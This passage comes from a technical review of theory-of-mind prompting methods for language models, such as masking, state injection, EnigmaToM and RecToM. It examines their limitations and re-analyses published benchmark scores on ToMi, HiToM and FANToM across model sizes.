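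Phone calls cause a similar problem. When Lin phones Adu about the flower, a program might place the call where Lin is. Adu's mask would then remove the call, even though it is how he learns about the flower. A mask can more easily handle news told in person, as long as the story includes the conversation. In FANToM, the others sometimes tell a returning character what they discussed, and a mask can keep those remarks because the character is there to hear them.

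Characters can also be present without perceiving an event. HiToM includes private remarks to one listener, but a rule based only on rooms would treat everyone in the room as hearing them. In a simpler case from ToMi, SymbolicToM treated everyone in the room as perceiving that "Olivia loves the skirt", although Olivia had not told anyone. *Perceptions to Beliefs* had to correct such labels before using them.

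Even people can find it hard to tell when someone starts listening. In FANToM, a newcomer may join by saying that the others are having an interesting conversation, which suggests that the newcomer has already heard some of it. The same researchers counted newcomers as listeners only from their first remark, because the conversations did not show when the newcomers started listening.

### When the order of the characters matters

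A mask only deletes events, so applying Anne's mask and then Sally's leaves the same events as applying them in the reverse order. EnigmaToM therefore cannot distinguish what Anne thinks Sally thinks from what Sally thinks Anne thinks. TimeToM's shared times and SymbolicToM's rule about witnesses have the same limitation.

In the longer milk story, Sally finds the milk in the cupboard, and only Anne was in the kitchen while Sally was out. Sally can infer that Anne moved it there, so she should expect Anne to look in the cupboard. But the two masks leave only the first three events, so the answer to this question is also "the fridge".

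Better information about who saw what would not fix this alone. In the chocolate story, the masks lead to at least one wrong answer whether or not Murat is marked as seeing the move.

| Question | Correct answer | Masks, if Murat saw the move | Masks, if Murat missed the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Murat look? | toy box | toy box | drawer |
| Where does Ayla think Murat will look? | drawer | toy box | drawer |
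| Where does Murat think Ayla will look? | toy box | toy box | drawer |

The second question depends on what Ayla thinks Murat saw, but the mask uses what he actually saw. Xu and colleagues cite Arslan and colleagues for the principle that people's beliefs about other minds depend only on information available to themselves. The mask violates this principle because Ayla doesn't know that Murat was at the window.

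Children make the same mistake. Arslan and colleagues gave 72 children aged five and six a version of the story in which the mother later moves the chocolate to a TV stand while Ayla and Murat are both away. When asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, a child who reports where the chocolate really is answers "the TV stand", and one who reports Murat's own belief answers "the toy box". The children answered correctly 17% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's own belief and 29% matched the real location. Masks that correctly record what each character saw would also produce "the toy box".

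Xu and colleagues recognise that the order of the characters matters. They note that Anne's belief about Sally's mental state differs from Sally's belief about Anne's, and use this to explain why SymbolicToM needs so many graphs. But they do not explain how masks that only delete events could preserve the difference. Their appendix works through a third-order question, "Where does Emma think Lily thinks William thinks the melon is?", but does not test the characters in a different order.

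In that story, changing the order of the names would not change the answer. The characters start in the same room and leave one at a time, and everyone still in the room sees who leaves. Lily leaves before Emma and William, so the events that all three saw end with her departure, when the melon was in the blue pantry. Stories like this cannot reveal the problem, which helps explain how EnigmaToM can do well on HiToM's nested questions while ignoring the order of the names.

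To handle the chocolate story, a program would have to record which events Ayla knows Murat perceived, and separately which events Murat knows Ayla perceived. With five characters, that means 20 records for second-order beliefs alone. Higher orders would need more, so much of the saving from using six graphs would disappear.

### When a character's view needs more than deletion

Hiding the events a character did not perceive can also remove facts the character learns later. If Sally returns to a kitchen with transparent containers, she can see that the milk is in the cupboard. But her mask has removed the sentence about the move, and the sentence about her return doesn't include the milk's location. SymbolicToM can restore this fact because the program gives a character who enters a room all the facts it has recorded about that room. This works for transparent containers but gives Sally knowledge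 she shouldn't have if the cupboard is closed.

Deleting whole sentences can also remove too much. In the story about Mark and his dog, Mark sees the dog run into the trees but cannot see the injured person there. If one sentence reports both the dog's run and the injured person, the program would have to rewrite it to remove only the injured person, because deleting the whole sentence would also hide what Mark saw.

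Wilf and colleagues add that taking someone's perspective sometimes means imagining information instead of removing it. They tried SimToM on 30 questions from CosmosQA, a benchmark based on real-life accounts. One question asked why the blogger's romantic interest had not replied to a message. The text mentioned studying only in passing, but GPT-3.5 added that this person might have been busy with schoolwork, which was needed to answer correctly. For other questions, it added made-up details that led to wrong answers, and in one case it based the person's whole perspective on something the text never mentioned.

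## Which remedy helps, and for which model sizes

Masking helps much more than state injection. In the fullest comparison of the two, masking alone raised the scores of all seven models on all three benchmarks, while state injection alone usually lowered them. The effect of model size is less clear, and the detailed scores support only part of the researchers' conclusions about it. Models from 2026 need little help with simple stories, but some still gain a lot from masking when beliefs are nested.

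### The EnigmaToM comparison

Xu and colleagues tested EnigmaToM, which combines both remedies, on seven models ranging from Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Newer models have since replaced all seven. For each benchmark, they averaged results over five samples of 100 stories (ToMi and HiToM) or 50 conversations (FANToM). Each sample had about 114 questions for ToMi and about 600 for HiToM or FANToM.

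The table shows each method's average accuracy across the seven models. EnigmaToM appears twice because its states can come from a prompted general model or from the generator fine-tuned on how-to articles.

| Method | ToMi | HiToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73% | 46% | 48% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 47% | 48% |
| SimToM | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| TimeToM | 68% | 44% | 36% |
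| Discrete World Models | 71% | 50% | 48% |
| PercepToM | 74% | 49% | 51% |
| EnigmaToM, prompted generator | 81% | 59% | 47% |
| EnigmaToM, fine-tuned generator | 81% | 49% | 55% |

One of the two versions of EnigmaToM had the highest score in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. This count slightly overstates how well the method works, because either version could have the top score and the better generator depended on the benchmark. Someone with a new kind of story would not know in advance which generator to use, and the wrong one can lead to a lower score than using neither. Gemma 2 27B scored 55% on FANToM when it answered directly and 46% with the prompted generator, and its score on HiToM fell from 53% to 48% with the fine-tuned one.

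SimToM, which has the model itself choose the events a character knows about, lowered ToMi scores for every model except Qwen2.5 72B. It raised HiToM scores for all seven models, although Gemma 2 9B gained only 0.2 points. The ToMi result conflicts with the original study by Wilf and colleagues, in which SimToM raised GPT-4's accuracy across all ToMi questions from 66.5% to 87.8%. The original prompts included hints, whereas Xu and colleagues supplied only the events and the questions. This may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models.

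The scores for TimeToM and PercepToM also call for some caution, because the developers' code was not available and Xu and colleagues rebuilt both methods from the published prompts. With Qwen2.5 72B, TimeToM had the highest ToMi score of any method (86.5%), but on FANToM the four smallest models scored only 25–30% with it, far below their scores when answering directly. Those models may have been unable to write the lists of events that the method needs, or the rebuilt version may have worked badly with them.

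### Each remedy on its own

Xu and colleagues removed one part of EnigmaToM at a time (an ablation) to find out which part produced the gains. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and the two models with at least 70 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and model | Neither | Injection only | Masking only | Both, prompted generator | Both, fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, Llama 3.3 70B | 76.7% | 69.3% | 83.4% | 82.8% | 78.7% |
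| ToMi, Qwen2.5 72B | 71.7% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ToMi, GPT-4o | 76.7% | 67.4% | 81.1% | 84.7% | 79.5% |
| HiToM, Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4% | 46.0% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 51.8% |
| HiToM, Qwen2.5 72B | 45.6% | 42.3% | 63.2% | 60.5% | 47.3% |
| HiToM, GPT-4o | 52.1% | 44.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% | 62.6% |
| FANToM, Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 50.0% | 60.7% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| FANToM, Qwen2.5 72B | 53.2% | 47.7% | 54.2% | 45.0% | 57.4% |
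| FANToM, GPT-4o | 47.6% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 53.1% | 55.3% |

The four smaller models show much the same pattern. Across all seven models, masking alone added an average of 10 points on ToMi, 15 on HiToM and 7 on FANToM. Injection alone lowered every model's score on ToMi, by an average of 7 points. It also lowered five of the seven scores on HiToM and four of the seven on FANToM.

The likely reason is that injected states spell out facts the character doesn't know. In the milk story, the added states would repeat the wrong answer, "the cupboard", without giving the model any more reason to reject it. *Who Knows What* (2026) calls this problem "objective-state leakage" and says that methods that reconstruct a character's perspective reduce it. Masking prevents it by removing Anne's move and the states attached to it.

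If leakage is the cause, injection alone should lower scores on false-belief questions but not on true-belief questions. Xu and colleagues do not report these scores separately. Their results by belief order do show that masking matters only for questions about beliefs. When they removed masking from the full method on ToMi, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 16 points on first-order belief questions and 27 on second-order ones, but did not change on factual questions.

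The wording of the questions could also explain part of the loss from injection alone. EnigmaToM's shortened questions work only if the masks have already removed the right events. In the full story about the melon, the answer to "Where does Emma think Lily thinks William thinks the melon is?" is the blue pantry, but the answer to the short version, "Where does William think the melon is?", is the red bucket. The paper does not make clear which wording the models received in the injection-only test. If they received the short version with the full story, some answers marked wrong were correct for the question asked.

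### Whether injection adds anything to masking

On ToMi, combining the two remedies improved GPT-4o's score over masking alone with the prompted generator, but not with the fine-tuned one. Masking alone scored 81.1%, while the combination scored 84.7% with the prompted generator and 79.5% with the fine-tuned one.

Xu and colleagues do not say whether they compared the masking-only scores with those of the prompted or the fine-tuned version. They write that on ToMi, removing the injected states hurt only Gemma 2 27B, but this fits neither comparison. Compared with the prompted version, removing them also hurt Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, and compared with the fine-tuned version, it hurt only Qwen2.5 7B.

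The choice of generator matters because it also determines the locations that the masks depend on. On HiToM, Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.6% with masking alone and 51.8% with both remedies and the fine-tuned generator. A few extra sentences alone are unlikely to explain the 21-point difference. If the masking-only test used locations from the prompted generator, as its similar scores suggest, the fine-tuned generator may have produced worse masks.

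Xu and colleagues conclude that injection is indispensable on FANToM. They argue that useful information is spread thinly through a conversation, so a short state such as "Breanna's knowledge of long-distance relationship methods is known" condenses a long remark into what the model needs. If they are right, injection helps on FANToM by summarising the text, whereas in a sparse story it is supposed to add what the text leaves out.

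The scores support this only weakly. With the fine-tuned generator, adding states to masking raised scores by 3.2 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 1.4 for GPT-4o, but by at most 0.3 for the other five models. With the prompted generator, all seven models scored lower with states added than with masking alone. The summaries may help when they are short and accurate, but most of EnigmaToM's advantage on FANToM comes from masking.

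### How the advantage changes with size

To isolate the effect of size, Xu and colleagues measured EnigmaToM's lead over the best competing method on four sizes of Qwen2.5. They report that as model size increased, the lead shrank slightly on ToMi, held steady on HiToM and grew on FANToM. Their explanation is that large models can handle ToMi's short stories without help but still struggle with long stories and conversations.

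The differences in the table are in percentage points, recalculated from the exact scores in the paper's appendix. According to the paper, its results are based on the prompted generator for ToMi and HiToM and on the fine-tuned one for FANToM.

| Benchmark and generator | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, prompted | −1.8 | −3.7 | +4.5 | −2.6 |
| ToMi, fine-tuned | +10.1 | +5.3 | +2.6 | −2.8 |
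| HiToM, prompted | +6.4 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +4.5 |
| FANToM, fine-tuned | +5.8 | −1.9 | −13.7 | +0.1 |

Only the HiToM result matches the description. On ToMi, the advantage shrinks steadily as models get larger when EnigmaToM uses the fine-tuned generator, but not when it uses the prompted one that the paper names. On FANToM, the advantage is largest for the smallest model, and at 32 billion parameters EnigmaToM did worse than a direct answer.

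These differences also depend on which competitor did best at each size. With the 72-billion-parameter model, TimeToM scores 86.5% on ToMi, which puts EnigmaToM behind rather than ahead. Compared with direct answers, the prompted version lowered the two smaller models' ToMi scores by about a point and raised the two larger models' scores by 11 or 12 points, so its benefit grew with size.

The researchers also compressed the largest model, storing each of its 72 billion parameters in 4 bits to save memory. Compression can reduce accuracy, so a drop in score at the largest size could be due to compression. On HiToM, for example, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 46% when answering directly, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 52%.

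### Whether a small model with help beats a large one without it

Xu and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 7B with EnigmaToM scores higher than an unaided Qwen2.5 72B. This would matter because a small model is much cheaper to run.

| Benchmark | 7B alone | 7B with EnigmaToM, fine-tuned generator | 72B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 72.2% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| HiToM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 45.6% |
| FANToM | 40.0% | 48.7% | 53.2% |

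The claim holds on ToMi, but the two models had equal scores there without EnigmaToM, so it had no gap to close. On HiToM, the small model scores only 0.1 points higher than the larger one, although the prompted generator raised the small model's score further, to 50.8%. On FANToM, EnigmaToM closes about two thirds of the gap between the models.

The 7-billion-parameter model also relies on the fine-tuned generator, a second model with 8 billion parameters that has to produce states for every event. The gain on ToMi is still substantial, but the comparison is between one large model and two small models with a program.

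### Whether larger models cope better with reporting bias

On ToMi and HiToM, removing the injected states often improved scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models handle reporting bias better. If so, a small model would still need to see the facts that a story omits, but a large model would already infer them, so it would gain little from the injected states and could lose accuracy when some of them are wrong.

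The study did not separately test this interpretation of the ablation. If it is right, adding states to masking should help small models and either do little for large ones or harm them. The table shows how much adding states changed each score, in percentage points.

| | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, prompted | −9.9 | −6.1 | +2.3 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +3.6 |
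| ToMi, fine-tuned | +2.0 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −2.1 | −4.7 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| HiToM, prompted | −0.3 | +1.4 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −3.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| FANToM, fine-tuned | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +3.2 | +1.4 |

The second and third rows roughly fit the hypothesis. The first row goes against it, because the states hurt the two smallest models most and helped GPT-4o. On FANToM, only two models clearly improved, both among the strongest. Many of the differences are also small. Five ToMi samples contain about 570 questions in total, so a change of two or three points could be due to chance.

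The strongest figures in favour of the hypothesis come from the paper's breakdown of FANToM by belief order. Removing the injected states lowered the scores of six of the models on first-order questions by 21 to 39 points, but did not lower GPT-4o's. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. According to the breakdown, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 points on factual questions, 31 on first-order questions and 16 on second-order questions, yet its overall score stayed at 48.7%. That is possible only if gains on other types of question offset these losses, which the breakdown does not show.

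Errors in the injected states could produce the same pattern without any difference in how models handle reporting bias. Suppose models always follow the states, and the states lead to the right answer 80% of the time. A weak model that would otherwise score 65% gains 15 points, and a strong model that would otherwise score 90% loses 10. The hand checks of the generated states found enough errors for this to matter.

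Results on HiToM's factual questions suggest that such errors play a part. These questions ask where an object really is, regardless of what any character believes, so a correct list of states should make the answer almost obvious. Yet five of the seven models scored 4 to 8 points higher without the injected states, so the states must have been wrong, or at least distracting.

ToMi and HiToM are also poorly suited to testing for an effect of reporting bias, because their stories state every change of location. A story like the one about Sally and the rubbish would be a better test. Researchers could give models of several sizes the original story, the story with correct states written by people, and the story with generated states. If larger models gained less than smaller ones even from the correct states, that would support the hypothesis. If larger models lost accuracy only with the generated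 states, errors in those states would be the better explanation.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* includes a similar comparison, but its tables describe mental states instead of locations. On DynToM, three models used either their own notes about each character's mental states or a correct table of them. Scores were higher with the table than with the notes, by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 for GPT-oss 20B. The correct information helped the largest model least, even though it scored only 14.5% with the table and so had room to improve. The size of the gain alone therefore doesn't show whether a model doesn't need the added states or can't use them.

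### Results from newer models

No published study seems to have run EnigmaToM on models from 2026. The closest test comes from Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, who discuss EnigmaToM but compare their own method, RecToM, with SimToM and TimeToM. RecToM also combines states with a character's perspective:

1. A language model turns each event into simple facts, and a program updates the state of the world.
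2. For the first character in the question, the method keeps what that character could observe. During events the character missed, it carries the character's last known state forward.
3. It builds the next character's view from the first character's view instead of from the full story.
4. The model answers from the last state in the final view.

Because of the third step, the order of the names matters, as it should. In the story about the chocolate, Ayla's version of Murat's view would leave out what he saw through the window, so the method should correctly answer that Ayla thinks Murat will look in the drawer. But the paper does not test this kind of story.

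The table shows accuracy on 400 HiToM questions and 324 FANToM belief questions. "RecToM without states" keeps only the events each character observed, so it is similar to masking alone.

| Benchmark and method | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM, step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| HiToM, SimToM | 89.8% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 83.8% |
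| HiToM, TimeToM | 90.3% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 70.3% |
| HiToM, RecToM without states | 93.0% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 88.3% |
| HiToM, RecToM | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| FANToM, step-by-step reasoning | 88.0% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 68.8% |
| FANToM, SimToM | 93.2% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 75.3% |
| FANToM, TimeToM | 92.3% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| FANToM, RecToM without states | 94.4% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 80.9% |
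| FANToM, RecToM | 97.5% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 86.1% |

SimToM still helped GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 considerably on HiToM but made almost no difference to the other two models, which already scored above 90%. Parameter counts don't reliably predict which models need help. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have nearly the same number of parameters, but their scores without a remedy differ by 14.5 points. Gemma 4 uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, which may partly explain the gap.

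Removing the states from RecToM lowered HiToM scores by 4 to 11 points, with the largest drop for Gemma 4. The states seem to help much more here than in EnigmaToM, which injects them into the story, but RecToM also uses them for more. The model uses them to judge who could observe each event, and they record what a character still believes after leaving. Without them, the model has to work out both from a list of events. States may be more useful for building a character's perspective than as extra sentences in the story.

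RecToM's near-perfect scores also depend on rules about who can observe what in each benchmark. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the method would need more help with stories that don't state this. On FANToM, where the rules are harder to apply, RecToM made some errors by treating a newcomer who heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

Masking can still harm newer models when a character has seen everything relevant. On BigToM's true-belief questions, SimToM lowered Gemma 4's accuracy from 88.0% to 78.5%, and TimeToM lowered it to 69.0%. On false-belief questions, SimToM lowered its accuracy by only one point. GPT-5.4 scored at least 98.5% on both types with or without SimToM. Hiding too much is therefore a bigger risk for Gemma 4, the weaker model.

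Older methods do not always help newer models. On HiToM, GPT-5.4 scored 77.8% with step-by-step reasoning but 69.8% with SymbolicToM, the belief-graph method from 2023. Qwen3.5 dropped from 90.5% to 78.0% in the same comparison. Lei and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to remarks between characters, which led SymbolicToM to update the wrong beliefs.

### States that include who heard what

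Yi and colleagues provide further evidence that added states help more when they include each character's perspective. On FANToM, their method, PDDL-Mind, raised average accuracy as follows:

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Discrete World Models | PDDL-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 70.9% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.4% | 69.8% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o scored 47.0% on FANToM with EnigmaToM's injected states and no masking, slightly below its score when answering directly. The studies used different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast with PDDL-Mind fits the leakage explanation, because EnigmaToM's states describe what is true, while PDDL-Mind's also record who heard each remark. The three models' scores differ by up to 6 points unaided but by less than 2 with PDDL-Mind, so the method mattered far more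 here than the model.

### Smaller models and worked examples

For models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including answered questions in the prompt can help more than either remedy. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* compared SimToM, SymbolicToM and written notes about beliefs with prompts containing answered questions from related stories. The table shows accuracy on HiToM.

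| Model | No help | Best of the three methods | With answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 47.5% (SymbolicToM) | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7% | 43.8% (written notes) | 60.6% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 32.6% | 34.8% (written notes) | 39.5% |

The best method also varied between benchmarks. On OpenToM, which has longer stories, SymbolicToM again helped Llama most, but SimToM was best for Qwen. Answered questions helped partly by making the task easier, since their answers could reveal facts relevant to the new question. Those answers would not be available for an unannotated story.

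### What the extra accuracy costs

All these methods make a model read and write more. Lei and colleagues found that on HiToM, GPT-5.4 used an average of about 600 tokens per question when reasoning step by step, 2,300 with SimToM, 3,000 with TimeToM and 6,600 with RecToM. SimToM and TimeToM each raised its score by about 12 points, and RecToM raised it by 22. On BigToM, where GPT-5.4 already scored 99%, RecToM added half a point and increased token use from 300 to 3,400 per question.
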